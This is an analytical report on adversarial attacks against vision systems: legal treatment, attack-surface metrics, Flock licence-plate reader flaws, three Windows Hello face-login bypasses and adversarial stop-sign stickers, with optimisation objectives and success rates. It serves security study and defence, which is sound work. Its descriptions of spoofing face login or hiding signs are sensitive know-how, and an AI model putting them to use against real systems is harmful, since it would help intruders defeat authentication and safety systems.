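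In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined whether the law treats fooling a classifier as hacking. Three of them had helped show that stickers could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The group found the law unclear and saw drawbacks to either answer. If fooling a classifier counts as hacking, prosecutors could pursue researchers, or people who alter their appearance to avoid face recognition. If it doesn't, companies may have less reason to protect their products against it, since some duties to secure a product depend on what the law regards as a security failure.

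Defacing or altering an official road sign is commonly an offence already, whether or not the change fools a camera, and someone who causes a crash on purpose has committed more serious crimes. Any gap in computer-crime law therefore matters less for road signs than for attacks that damage nothing physical, such as images that people upload to an online service.

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined the legal risks that researchers face. US courts disagreed at the time about whether someone with permission to use a computer breaks the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. As a result, several kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, including poisoning and model theft, could be illegal in one part of the country and lawful in another. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading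 of the law in a pending case, and argued that this would improve security because more people could test systems.

The Court did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a researcher with an ordinary account probably doesn't exceed authorised access merely by uploading adversarial images to a vision service. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, and the case didn't concern the damage provision, which fits adversarial examples best.

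In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though companies can still sue. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" and who take care to avoid harm. A researcher who calls an adversarial example a vulnerability therefore has a stronger claim to the policy's protection than one who calls the same test a study of robustness.

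A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems has a similar pair of offences. Illegal access requires infringing a security measure. Inputting data can count as illegal interference, but only if it seriously hinders or interrupts the system, which one mislabelled picture on a website would rarely do. A thief who unlocks a stolen phone with a mask is in a different position under either legal system, because the classifier is itself the security measure and fooling it gives the thief access.

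## What is an attack surface, and how far does the idea carry over to machine learning?

A company that sells a camera product has to protect it however the law classifies a misread image, so it needs to know where an attacker could reach the product. Security engineers find these places through attack-surface analysis. They list every place where someone can send data into a system or get data out, judge how much damage an attacker could do through each one and how much effort it would take, and then close or restrict as many as they can.

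The idea of an attack surface applies well to the software around a vision model but poorly to the model itself, because a camera has to accept whatever is in front of it and nobody can list the images that the model will get wrong.

### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing compare the security of a new version of Windows with that of the one before by counting the features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections, web server add-ons and guest accounts. The number of known bugs is a poor guide to security because an attacker may use a bug that nobody else has found yet, and the number of published vulnerabilities ignores how a particular machine is set up.

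Each feature has a weight. A background service counts for 0.4 points, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so switching off a service that does both removes 2.1 points. The score is the sum over 20 kinds of feature. After an administrator worked through a security checklist, the score for Windows NT 4.0 with its web server fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and the score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down in this way had escaped the Code Red worm, which is anecdotal evidence for the idea that fewer opportunities mean fewer successful attacks.

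Howard and his co-authors warn against relying much on the total, because it combines different kinds of features. A machine with 50 open connections and no weakly protected files can get about the same score as one with no open connections and 50 such files, though the two need different repairs. They also advise against comparing Windows with Linux, since the features and the likely attackers differ. They recommend comparing versions or configurations of one system, one kind of feature at a time.

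### Two mail servers compared

Wing's group at Carnegie Mellon University later replaced the hand-picked features with three things that an analyst can look for in any program. Entry and exit points are the functions through which data come in or go out. Channels are the connections that the program opens, such as a network port. Untrusted data items are files that the program uses and that an attacker may also be able to read or change. Each of these adds a ratio to the total for its kind:

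$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{damage potential}}{\text{effort}}$$

A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller needs. A function that runs as root, the Unix account with full privileges, has a damage value of 5. If anyone can call it without logging in, the effort value is 1 and the function contributes 5 points. If callers have to log in first, the effort value is 3 and the function contributes 5/3, or about 1.7 points.

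The group measured Courier and Cyrus, two programs that give people access to email on a server. They are similar in size, with roughly 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code.

| | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit points | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Untrusted data items | 72.13 | 66.50 |

Courier does worse in the first row largely because 56 of its entry and exit points run as root and are open to people who haven't logged in. (The terms published for Courier's 522.00 add up to about 474, still well above the figure for Cyrus.) Cyrus does worse on channels because it opens one more network port, through which users edit their mail filters. The three totals aren't combined, so neither program is better overall. Cyrus is the better choice for an operator who fears that an intruder will gain extra privileges on the server, and Courier for one who worries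 about open ports.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and the choice can change the result. In a second comparison of two file-transfer servers, Wu-FTPD had a larger total for entry and exit points than ProFTPD, 392.33 against 312.99. When the group spaced the privilege values much further apart, ProFTPD had the larger total, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. For the mail servers, hardly any choice of weights changed the order, because Courier has many more entry and exit points.

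The effort in the ratio is roughly the work factor, which is the time, money, skill and access that an attack requires. Saltzer and Schroeder made it a principle of secure design in 1975. Few systems can keep every attacker out, so designers try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

### From the scene to the decision

A vision system is a series of components that leads from a scene to an action, and an attacker may target any of them. Some components have ordinary software flaws, in code or settings that a person wrote and can correct, while others have learned flaws, which training left in the model's parameters.

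The chain starts with the objects and light in front of the camera. Anyone who can stand there can send data into the system without touching it. The sensor has physical limits, so a bright reflection can wash out part of the picture before any software runs. Someone who gets into the link between the camera and the computer can bypass the scene and send their own pictures. Protecting that link is ordinary security work, with logins and encryption.

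Next, software decodes the image file and resizes it. Decoders handle complicated formats, and a malformed file can exploit a buffer overflow before the model receives any input. This matters more for a website that accepts uploads than for a roadside camera that takes its own pictures. Attackers can also exploit resizing. A program might shrink a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction. An attacker who sets just those pixels, 1% of the picture, controls everything the model receives, while a person who looks at the original sees mostly the other 99%. The fault is in the resizing rule, not the model, and a programmer can remove it by averaging each 10-by-10 block of pixels instead.

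The machine-learning libraries that run the model are large programs with ordinary software flaws, such as the TensorFlow buffer overflow that Spring and colleagues use as an example. An attacker can also use the model file. PyTorch, a widely used library, has traditionally saved models in a format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. PyTorch offers a restricted loading mode to prevent this, but in 2025 a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code anyway. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. The parameters in the same file may also contain learned flaws, which no new version is guaranteed to remove.

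A query interface that lets outsiders send the model pictures and see its answers is both an entry and an exit point. Returning a label without confidence scores, or limiting the number of queries, raises the work factor. Someone who can add or relabel training pictures may plant errors months before the product exists, and a count of open connections on the finished camera will not include that route.

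After the model comes the program logic that turns its output into an action: a threshold, a comparison with a list, a rule for combining several models. People wrote this part, so its flaws are ordinary ones, even if they show up only when a model is wrong or unsure. The last link may be a person who checks the result. (Where the model also follows written instructions, a picture can carry those as well.)

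### A roadside licence-plate reader

Automatic licence-plate readers are a good test of the method because thieves and security researchers have opened some up. The best-documented ones come from Flock Safety, a US company whose cameras photograph passing cars and let police search the results. About 120,000 of its cameras are installed across the country, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

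The table applies the analysis to a reader of this kind. The remedies are general ones, and Flock may already use some of them.

| Route | Who can reach it | Work factor | Gain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number plate, through the lens | Any driver | Minutes for a cover, spray or swapped plate; much more skill for a computed pattern | One car goes unread or passes for another | Read several frames; compare the plate with the car's make and colour |
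| Debug interface on the device | Someone who can get to the camera | Disputed: expert hardware knowledge, or about 30 seconds | Control of that camera | Disable the interface; install updates |
| Wi-Fi and the camera-feed program | Possibly anyone within radio range | Low once a password is known | Images and administrative functions | Remove test passwords; require a login |
| Storage | Someone who takes the camera down | Tools, some forensic skill and the risk of arrest | Footage, software and perhaps the model file | Keep the key off readable storage; delete images sooner |
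| Training data | Labelling staff and contractors | Access to the work, then a long wait | Errors in every camera that receives the model | Have several people label each picture; check samples |
| List of wanted plates and matching rule | Police staff, or someone whose report they enter | One incomplete entry | Alerts about the wrong car | Require the full plate, or mark partial matches clearly |
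| The officer's check | Whoever can cause an alert | Nothing further | A wrongful stop | Show the photograph beside the full wanted plate |

The evidence is strongest for the device itself. In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines took a Flock reader apart and documented flaws that could give an attacker root access, several of which now have CVE numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* describes a debug interface with improper access control and rates its severity 6.4 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-47824* rates a related flaw, unencrypted storage of program code, only 2.0 because the attacker needs physical access and gains little. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) gives a score of 7.5 to readers shipped with a development network's Wi-Fi credentials in clear text. The program that handles the camera feed exposed administrative functions without requiring a login, according to the CVE text repeated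 in AKAOMA's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*.

Flock and its critics disagree mainly about the work factor, which is the effort an attack takes. Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge" of its hardware. *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* (Tsui, 2026) reports that some experts think a camera can be hacked in as little as 30 seconds. These claims can both be right, because an expert needs a long time to find a flaw in unfamiliar hardware, but other people can repeat the steps quickly once the expert has published them. Estimates of the work factor therefore go out of date, usually because the attack has become easier.

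Physical access was also a weak barrier. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of hackers took down a Flock camera above a road and copied nearly everything stored on it. An encryption key left on an unencrypted part of the storage unlocked much of the video and many of the pictures, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026). Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The hackers obtained 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Flock had said a year earlier that images stay on a device only briefly after upload. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless the camera had not yet uploaded most of the files.

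The copied camera ran Android 8.1 with security patches only up to June 2018, although Flock had built the software in June 2025. In *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, Lee (2026) found this by reading the published files, but could not test whether known attacks on that Android version work on the camera. Flock said it had received no report through its disclosure process and did not have enough detail to assess the claims.

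These flaws are unrelated to how well the model reads plates. In its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), Flock Safety promised familiar remedies, including over-the-air software updates and better factory settings for new devices.

The training route is less well documented. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build Its Surveillance AI* describes an exposed online panel that displayed metrics from Flock's labelling work. Viewing metrics is very different from changing labels, but someone who inspected only the camera would have missed the panel.

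### Altered plates and human review

A driver who wants to avoid a plate reader needs no access to any of this. The clear spray that Gilmer and colleagues mention may be enough, and so may a cover or mud over the characters. A driver can also fit plates stolen from another car. The reader then gets every character right but the police still look for the wrong vehicle, so a more robust model would not help. Comparing the plate with the make and colour of the car might help, and Flock's cameras already record both.

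Computing a pattern that makes the model misread a plate is the option that takes the most work. The pattern has to work at different distances and angles, and a plate reader may photograph each car several times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern fools the model in 70% of frames and the system needs one correct reading out of five. If the frames were independent, the car would escape only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. The true figure would be higher because frames of the same car are alike, but each additional frame still lowers the chance of escape.

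Gilmer and colleagues point out that human review limits the harm from a misread plate, because a person who looks at the photograph can correct the model. This works for a toll road that sends unreadable plates to a clerk. It helps less when police are looking for wanted plates, because if the model misreads one, there is no alert and nobody has a reason to look at the photograph.

People do see false matches, but they can fail to catch them. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a writer whom police arrested in 2026 while he was driving a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet. Police were looking for the New Jersey plate 34 03 DTM, but someone had entered it as 34 DTM, leaving out the small middle digits. The plate reader also ignored the small digits on the writer's plate, 34 10 DTM, and reported a match. Police were tracking four other cars with the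 same plate pattern around Minnesota that week.

Flock said the system had worked as intended. A spokesman explained that police want alerts for partial plates and that the company trains officers to compare the full plate before they act. By this account, the match was a design choice, and the alert would have gone out even if the model had read the small digits. The police interface also displays warnings about possible mistakes, but these evidently don't ensure that an officer checks. No attacker was involved, but someone who could get a short string of characters onto the list would achieve the same result without knowing anything about machine learning.

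### What researchers with full access found

Outsiders rarely get to examine how the parts of a large commercial system fit together, so *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few accounts from inside. The team, most of them at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and developed attacks against them. The paper doesn't name the products or give success rates, so readers can't check how serious the findings were.

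The vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. In one pattern, the first model failed to stop invalid inputs, so later models received data their developers had not prepared them for. An input designed by an attacker could then compromise the whole system. Even inputs that were merely odd made the later components behave unpredictably, which revealed information that would help an attacker search. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors.

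The team also concluded that much cruder attacks were more likely than carefully computed ones, and just as hard to stop. An attacker who can upload files to a cloud service can replace the picture. An attacker who can reach the system only through a camera needs a physical object or a projector, which costs much more, and an object that also fools a depth sensor is harder to make and easier to notice. In video, physical attacks tended to work in some frames and fail in others, so the team suggests treating a label that keeps changing as a warning sign.

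Even attackers who knew every component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, as a cash machine does after wrong PINs. A phone's face login can do this, but a roadside plate reader has to photograph every car. The driver doesn't see what it read, so an attacker learns little from driving past, but someone who has taken a camera home can test plates on it as often as they like.

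Three standard practices of computer security were hard to apply to machine learning. The first was input checking. A web form can reject text that is too long, but engineers often had no definition of a valid picture, and their checks were more improvised than the models they protected. One reason is that image datasets give a printed or projected object the same label as a real one, so a model trained on them is not taught to tell the two apart.

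The second difficulty was updating a model, because other programs came to depend on the exact form of its output. For example, a search engine for vehicles might store a list of numbers for every photograph, and a new model would produce numbers that don't match the stored ones. Engineers then had to run the old model, with its known weaknesses, beside the new one until enough new data had built up.

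The third was open design. Many security engineers want a system's design to be public, so that more people can find its flaws and nobody relies on a secret that may leak. But publishing a model's parameters exposes it to white-box attacks, the most efficient kind. The designers the team observed preferred to keep their systems obscure. The Flock theft shows how little obscurity protects a device on a pole, since anyone who copies one camera may get a model that thousands of others run.

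### Where the counting breaks down

Engineers usually protect a risky entry point by closing it, or at least by requiring a login. They can't do this with a plate reader's main entry point, its lens, because the reader has to photograph whatever strangers put in front of it. Engineers can make some alterations harder by narrowing the view or using infrared light, but they can't require drivers to prove that a plate is genuine before the camera photographs it.

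A deeper difficulty lies in what counts as an error. Howard and colleagues define a system's vulnerabilities through the difference between what it can do and what its designers intended:

$$\text{Vul} = \text{Beh}(\text{Actual}) - \text{Beh}(\text{Intend})$$

Here Beh is the set of everything a system might do. Their example is a buffer overflow in a program that should process any text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. That one rule defines both the intended behaviour and every input that causes trouble. A plate reader should return the characters on the plate, but it needs a trained model because no one can write that as a rule about pixel values.

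The count also doesn't measure how many inputs at one entry point cause errors. A greyscale picture of a plate, 100 pixels wide and 30 high, can take about 10⁷²²⁵ different forms, all of which arrive through one lens. Two plate readers with identical ports, files and privileges would get the same score even if one misread 5% of altered plates and the other 95%.

An analyst might try to repair this by using the work needed to find an error as the effort in the ratio, much as the work-factor column in the table does. That is sensible for a rough ranking, but the number depends on the best attack anyone has tried. The logit-pairing defence, for example, looked much stronger before other researchers ran a longer attack on a released version. Whether a port requires a password, by contrast, doesn't depend on how long anyone has spent attacking it.

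Another problem with adding up components separately is that the sum ignores how services and channels interact, as Howard and colleagues admit. Evtimov and colleagues found many of the flaws they report in such interactions. The sum can also rise when a system becomes harder to attack. For example, Evtimov and colleagues recommend having several models check each other. This may well make attacks harder, but it also adds code, model files and connections, so the measured attack surface grows.

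Finally, retraining a model has broader effects than patching a program. Adding the missing length check changes the program's behavior only for texts longer than 512 characters. Retraining adjusts a great many parameters and may change the answer for any picture, including ones the old model classified correctly, as adversarial training did with foggy photographs. The vendor therefore has to test everything again.

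For this reason, Evtimov and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences in front of it, which engineers can replace quickly when a new attack appears. Such a filter makes attacks harder, but if it is itself a trained model, it has its own flaws from training. Flock could in principle fix many of the vulnerabilities in its cameras' Android software with patches that Google published years ago. To stop a new pattern from fooling the plate reader, the company would have to collect examples, then build a filter or retrain the model, and expect drivers to try another pattern.

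## What does attack-surface analysis show about a face login system?

Windows Hello lets people log in to a Windows computer with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. Researchers fooled its face login in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time in a different way. Two of the attacks put something in front of the camera, and the other replaced the camera.

Face login needs an infrared lamp and a near-infrared camera, which usually sit beside an ordinary colour camera. Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red that people can see, so the computer can photograph a user in a dark room without dazzling them. The software then decides whether the face matches the one the user enrolled and whether a live person is present. Showing the sensor a photograph, screen or mask is a presentation attack, and the checks against it are called anti-spoofing or liveness detection.

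In all three cases the attacker needed the computer itself and at least one near-infrared picture of its user.

| Attack | Entry point | Further equipment | Assumption that failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph (2017) | The lens | A printer | A flat picture will not pass for a live face | A newer Windows version with stricter anti-spoofing switched on, then a new enrolment |
| Device posing as a camera (2021) | The USB port | A programmable USB device | Whatever a camera sends is what is in front of it | Accept only cameras that the user has enrolled with or approved |
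| Near-infrared display (2025) | The lens | A modified screen, under $400 | No screen can show a near-infrared picture | Require the colour camera to see a face too |

### A photograph and a false camera

In 2017 the German security firm SySS printed an adjusted near-infrared photograph of a user's face and held it up to the camera. SySS's *Biometricks* reports that, with default settings, every version of Windows 10 the firm tried accepted the printout, both on a Dell laptop with an add-on camera and on a Microsoft Surface Pro 4. Only some hardware supported Windows's optional enhanced anti-spoofing mode. With this mode on, the Surface still accepted the printout under the older version 1607 but rejected it under versions 1703 and 1709.

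In their advisory, *Microsoft Windows Hello Face Authentication*, Deeg and Buchegger (2017) recommend updating Windows, switching on the stricter mode and then setting up face login again. People could easily have skipped the last step, but the printout still worked if a user updated from a vulnerable version and kept the old enrolment. An administrator who checked only version numbers would have counted that computer as fixed.

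In the 2021 attack, described in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023), a team at the security firm CyberArk bypassed the camera lens by programming a USB device to identify itself as a compatible camera and send stored pictures. A USB device reports its own identity, and the USB specification provides no way for the computer to verify it. The team sent genuine near-infrared frames of the user, with pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob in place of the colour video. Windows logged them in, so it was evidently ignoring the colour pictures. A single genuine infrared frame was enough, once the device also satisfied what Tsarfati took to be a simple check for change between frames.

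Microsoft responded by restricting which cameras could be used for face login (*KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466*, 2021). Windows now trusts the camera a user enrols with, and people who had enrolled before the update had to confirm with their PIN once. Cautious users can also bar all external cameras from face login. Computers with Enhanced Sign-in Security turned on were already protected. This feature, which is separate from the similarly named enhanced anti-spoofing, uses special hardware, drivers and firmware to protect the path from the camera to Windows.

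In CyberArk's August 2021 assessment, Tsarfati thought an attacker could still get past the fix by copying an external camera that the computer already trusted. This is harder than the original attack because the attacker has to know which camera to copy, and the option to block external cameras should prevent it.

### A screen for infrared light

Hu, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Red Bleed*, showed that an attacker can replay a video of the user's face to a near-infrared login camera. An ordinary screen gives off so little near-infrared light that the video looks black to the camera, so they modified a small liquid-crystal display to show near-infrared video, using parts that cost less than $400.

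The team recruited 22 volunteers, men and women in their 20s to 60s from seven countries, who enrolled their faces on a laptop running Windows 11 with default settings. The team then recorded a few seconds of near-infrared video of each volunteer and played it to camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo, 20 times per volunteer on each module. Every try succeeded, which works out to 1,320 successes.

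The 1,320 tries were not fully independent. The same laptop and the same Microsoft software processed the pictures from all three modules, so the results are better evidence about Windows than about the three manufacturers. The tries also covered only 22 faces. If those faces had been a random sample, 22 successes out of 22 would show with 95% confidence that the attack works on at least 87% of people, which is still far too many for a login system.

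Picture quality affected how often the attack worked. In an earlier test on one person, video from the HP module's low-resolution camera fooled the Lenovo module only 55% of the time. A still photograph on the display didn't work at all, which Hu and colleagues attribute to improvements Microsoft made after earlier attacks.

Since few attackers have infrared video of their victim, the team also trained a generative model to turn colour video into near-infrared video. They tested the generated video only on the HP module, where it succeeded in 430 of 440 tries (97.73%). (The paper's introduction gives 97.93%, but no whole number of successes in 440 produces that rate.) All ten failures involved the one white American volunteer, and the team suspects this is because the training pictures show almost only Asian faces.

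This version of the attack is less practical than it sounds, because an attacker still needs an infrared picture of the victim, and photographs from social media aren't enough. Hu and colleagues trained the generative model on nine matched pairs of colour and near-infrared pictures of each volunteer. With one pair, success fell to 61.25%. They expect that a larger training set would remove the need for an infrared picture of the victim, but they had no such set to test this.

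Enhanced anti-spoofing stopped the attack. That mode also requires a good colour picture, which the display didn't provide. But the mode was off by default, and with it on, login takes longer, works less well in poor light and fails if the webcam's privacy shutter is closed.

### The end of login in the dark

The team reported the flaw to Microsoft and the three manufacturers in September 2024, and the manufacturers left the fix to Microsoft. On 8 April 2025, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-26644 and released an update. After the update, according to the release note quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark*, face login "requires color cameras to see a visible face". Users who had been logging in from dark rooms found they no longer could.

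Microsoft's severity score of 5.1 is based on a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is odd, because someone who logs in as the user can normally read the user's files. Rating that loss as high too would raise the score to 6.7.

In late 2026, Windows Hello still required colour as well as infrared images, but people could log in from a dark room again if their screen was bright enough. Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition* explains that Windows can now brighten the screen to light the user's face when the infrared camera detects a face but the colour camera has too little light. Windows 11 Forum's *Turn On or Off Auto Adjust Screen Brightness during Face Recognition* traces the feature to a test version of 16 October 2026. Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence*, published a month later, acknowledges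 that users had found low light "a common point of failure".

Users could get around the requirement by disabling the webcam in the Windows device settings, which made face login use only the infrared camera again. Windows Central's *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark* tested this workaround. A thief at the login screen can't normally change this setting, but a user who changes it for convenience may well reopen the route that the update closed.

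An attacker now has to get past two cameras at once, but it is difficult to say how much harder this makes the attack. Microsoft's release note requires a visible face but doesn't specify that it must match the user's. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on other face recognition systems, called Hua-pi, that presented colour, near-infrared and depth information together. They doubt that Hua-pi would have beaten Windows Hello, because the infrared part of the attack was a printed photograph. They have more confidence in sensors that measure depth, such as the one in Apple's Face ID, since a flat screen has no depth, but they didn't test Face ID.

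Each fix also protects only one entry point. The list of trusted cameras doesn't help when a genuine camera is filming a screen. Requiring a colour picture wouldn't stop a false camera, which can send a colour picture as easily as an infrared one.

A further change narrows the attack surface for both. Microsoft announced in November 2026 that users will have to enter their PIN after a restart before they can use face login. It presented this mainly as a matter of consistency, but the requirement also means that someone who steals a switched-off laptop will need the PIN before they can try a picture of the owner's face.

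### A perturbation that nobody computed

The public record, Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), gives the cause as "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations", which is the title of CWE-1039, the weakness class for fooled recognition systems. But Hu and colleagues corrected the brightness of their video so that it looked more like a live face through the login camera, then played it. They didn't know how the recogniser worked and computed no perturbation against it.

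The face-comparison component then gave the correct answer, because the display showed the user's face. But the system wrongly decided that a live person was present.

The classification is still defensible because CWE-1039 uses the broad sense of "adversarial example", which covers a replayed video that passes for a living person. But anyone who takes the word "perturbations" literally will wrongly conclude that this attack beat a widely used product with small perturbations.

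CWE-290, authentication bypass by spoofing, would have fitted at least as well. Deeg and Buchegger chose it for the printed photograph, which had no CVE number when they published. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) gives the false camera a severity of 5.7 and no weakness class. OpenCVE's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* shows in its change history that CWE-290 was added a year later. A printed face and a displayed face, held up to the same kind of camera, are therefore in different classes, and only the displayed face will appear in a count of attacks on machine learning.

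Microsoft's fix doesn't match the label either. It changed which sensors must report a face, and the release note lists no change to the recogniser. Making the recogniser more robust to perturbations wouldn't have helped, because one that tolerates small changes in a picture of the user would accept a slightly imperfect replay at least as readily as a less robust one.

### Patterns computed against the recogniser

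Other researchers have attacked near-infrared face recognition in the way that the record's wording suggests, although they used research models and not Windows Hello. Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, computed patterns for printed eyeglass frames. The models they attacked turn each face into a list of numbers and compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The core of an impersonation attack is

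$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g_t\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g_s\big)$$

Here *x* is a picture of the attacker, *δ* is the pattern on the glasses and *f* is the model. The lists *g*ₜ and *g*ₛ come from stored pictures of the target and the attacker, respectively. The pattern is meant to make the attacker resemble the target more and themselves less. It must stay within the frames, which cover about 8% of the picture, but there is no limit *ε* on how much each pixel may change. Cohen and Sharif added terms that keep the similarity to other people low, smooth the pattern and favour printable shades. They also optimised over small changes in pose and the position of the glasses.

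Three people wore the printed glasses, and the team took ten test pictures of each person for each attack on each of six models. On average, 98% of the pictures succeeded when the wearer only had to be mistaken for somebody else, and 78% succeeded when the wearer had to pass for one randomly chosen person. Impersonation succeeded in only 37% of pictures against the one model that had been adversarially trained against patches. Results on that model varied widely by wearer, with one person succeeding in all ten pictures and the other two succeeding in one picture between them.

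Only the impersonation figures matter for a login system, because a thief it doesn't recognise stays locked out. Even the 78% figure probably overstates the danger, because these models always choose the most similar person in a gallery, whereas a login system can reject everyone. The attack also used full knowledge of each model. When the team tested glasses made for one model on another, impersonation worked in at most 37% of pictures between closely related models, and never between those models and the one with a different design.

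Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, needed less knowledge of the model. They put patches of infrared-absorbing ink, which people can hardly see, on the face. They searched by trial and error for the patches' shapes and positions, using only the labels and probabilities that a model returned. In a 35-second video of a face turning in different directions, the ink caused errors in about 82% of frames, averaged over four models, compared with 64% for Cohen and Sharif's glasses.

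As a control, Xie and colleagues also applied the ink at random, which caused errors in about 46% of frames. On one model, random ink caused errors in 91% of frames, compared with 95% for the optimised patches, so covering skin was nearly enough. On another, the figures were 14% for random ink and 80% for the optimised patches, so most of the effect came from the optimisation. These figures are for avoiding recognition. For impersonation with real ink, the paper reports how far the true person's score fell, but not how often the model matched the face to the intended target.

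Neither study tested a commercial login or a liveness check. Hu and colleagues doubt that such artefacts would get past anti-spoofing. Their doubt is reasonable for a strange pattern that covers much of the face, but less so for glasses, because the wearer is a live person whose real face is in front of both cameras. Microsoft's colour requirement wouldn't obviously stop the glasses, though a more robust recogniser might.

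A thief would still have trouble computing the pattern. The published methods need either the model's parameters or a score for every attempt, but the Windows login screen only accepts or rejects a face. Replaying a video requires no knowledge of the model, only an infrared recording of the laptop's owner.

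## Do attacks on a road-sign model still work on the whole car?

The studies of patterned glasses and infrared ink tested only research models. For road signs, researchers have also tested cars that people can buy. Published attacks that hide a sign from a research model had no effect on most of these cars, although two of the attacks worked every time on one car's stop-sign display. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there have worked better, partly because many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

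### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Because a moving car films a sign from changing distances and angles, the team computed a single pattern *δ* that works on average over many photographs of the sign:

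$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M\delta),\; y^{*})\big]$$

*x*ᵢ is one of the photographs, *y*\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and a low loss *L* means the classifier is close to giving that label. The mask *M* confines the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti, *T*ᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit each photograph, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

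The team attacked two classifiers that it had built, so it knew all their parameters. No car's own software processed any of the images. The first classifier distinguished 17 common US signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. To test the stickers, the team filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, cropped the sign by hand from every tenth frame and gave the crops to the classifiers. The first classifier gave the intended wrong label to 84.8% of the frames, and the second to 87.5%. With a rougher, partly random crop, the first gave the intended label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time, while the second did so 60% and 100% of the time.

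### Classifiers and detectors

Other researchers doubted that such signs would affect a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The detection program YOLO found signs altered by a multi-step attack 45% as often as unaltered ones from half a metre. From a metre and a half, it found them 96% as often, because the fine pattern was no longer visible. But YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One coarser pattern, designed to fool a classifier, worked better from further away.

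In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on videos published by Eykholt and colleagues. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Unlike a classifier, which receives a picture almost entirely filled by the sign, a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. It draws its box inexactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign. The stickers had been computed against other models, so the test showed that they didn't transfer to these detectors but didn't establish that detectors were safe.

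The word "currently" in the title was justified, because within two months the same group had patterns that worked. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented them. Eykholt's group then adapted its stickers to attack YOLO directly. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), these fooled the detector in 85% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The paper left open whether the attack would work on real autonomous vehicles.

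### Four cars on a parking-structure roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding a sign on cars sold in the US. All three methods had transferred between research models. For this black-box test, the researchers used public detectors to design stickers, then put them on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign.

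The team borrowed or rented four recent cars, which it calls C1 to C4, from best-selling brands. It drove each past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times for each combination, and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign. Pairing each of the three methods with each of the two public detectors gives six attacks on each function of each car.

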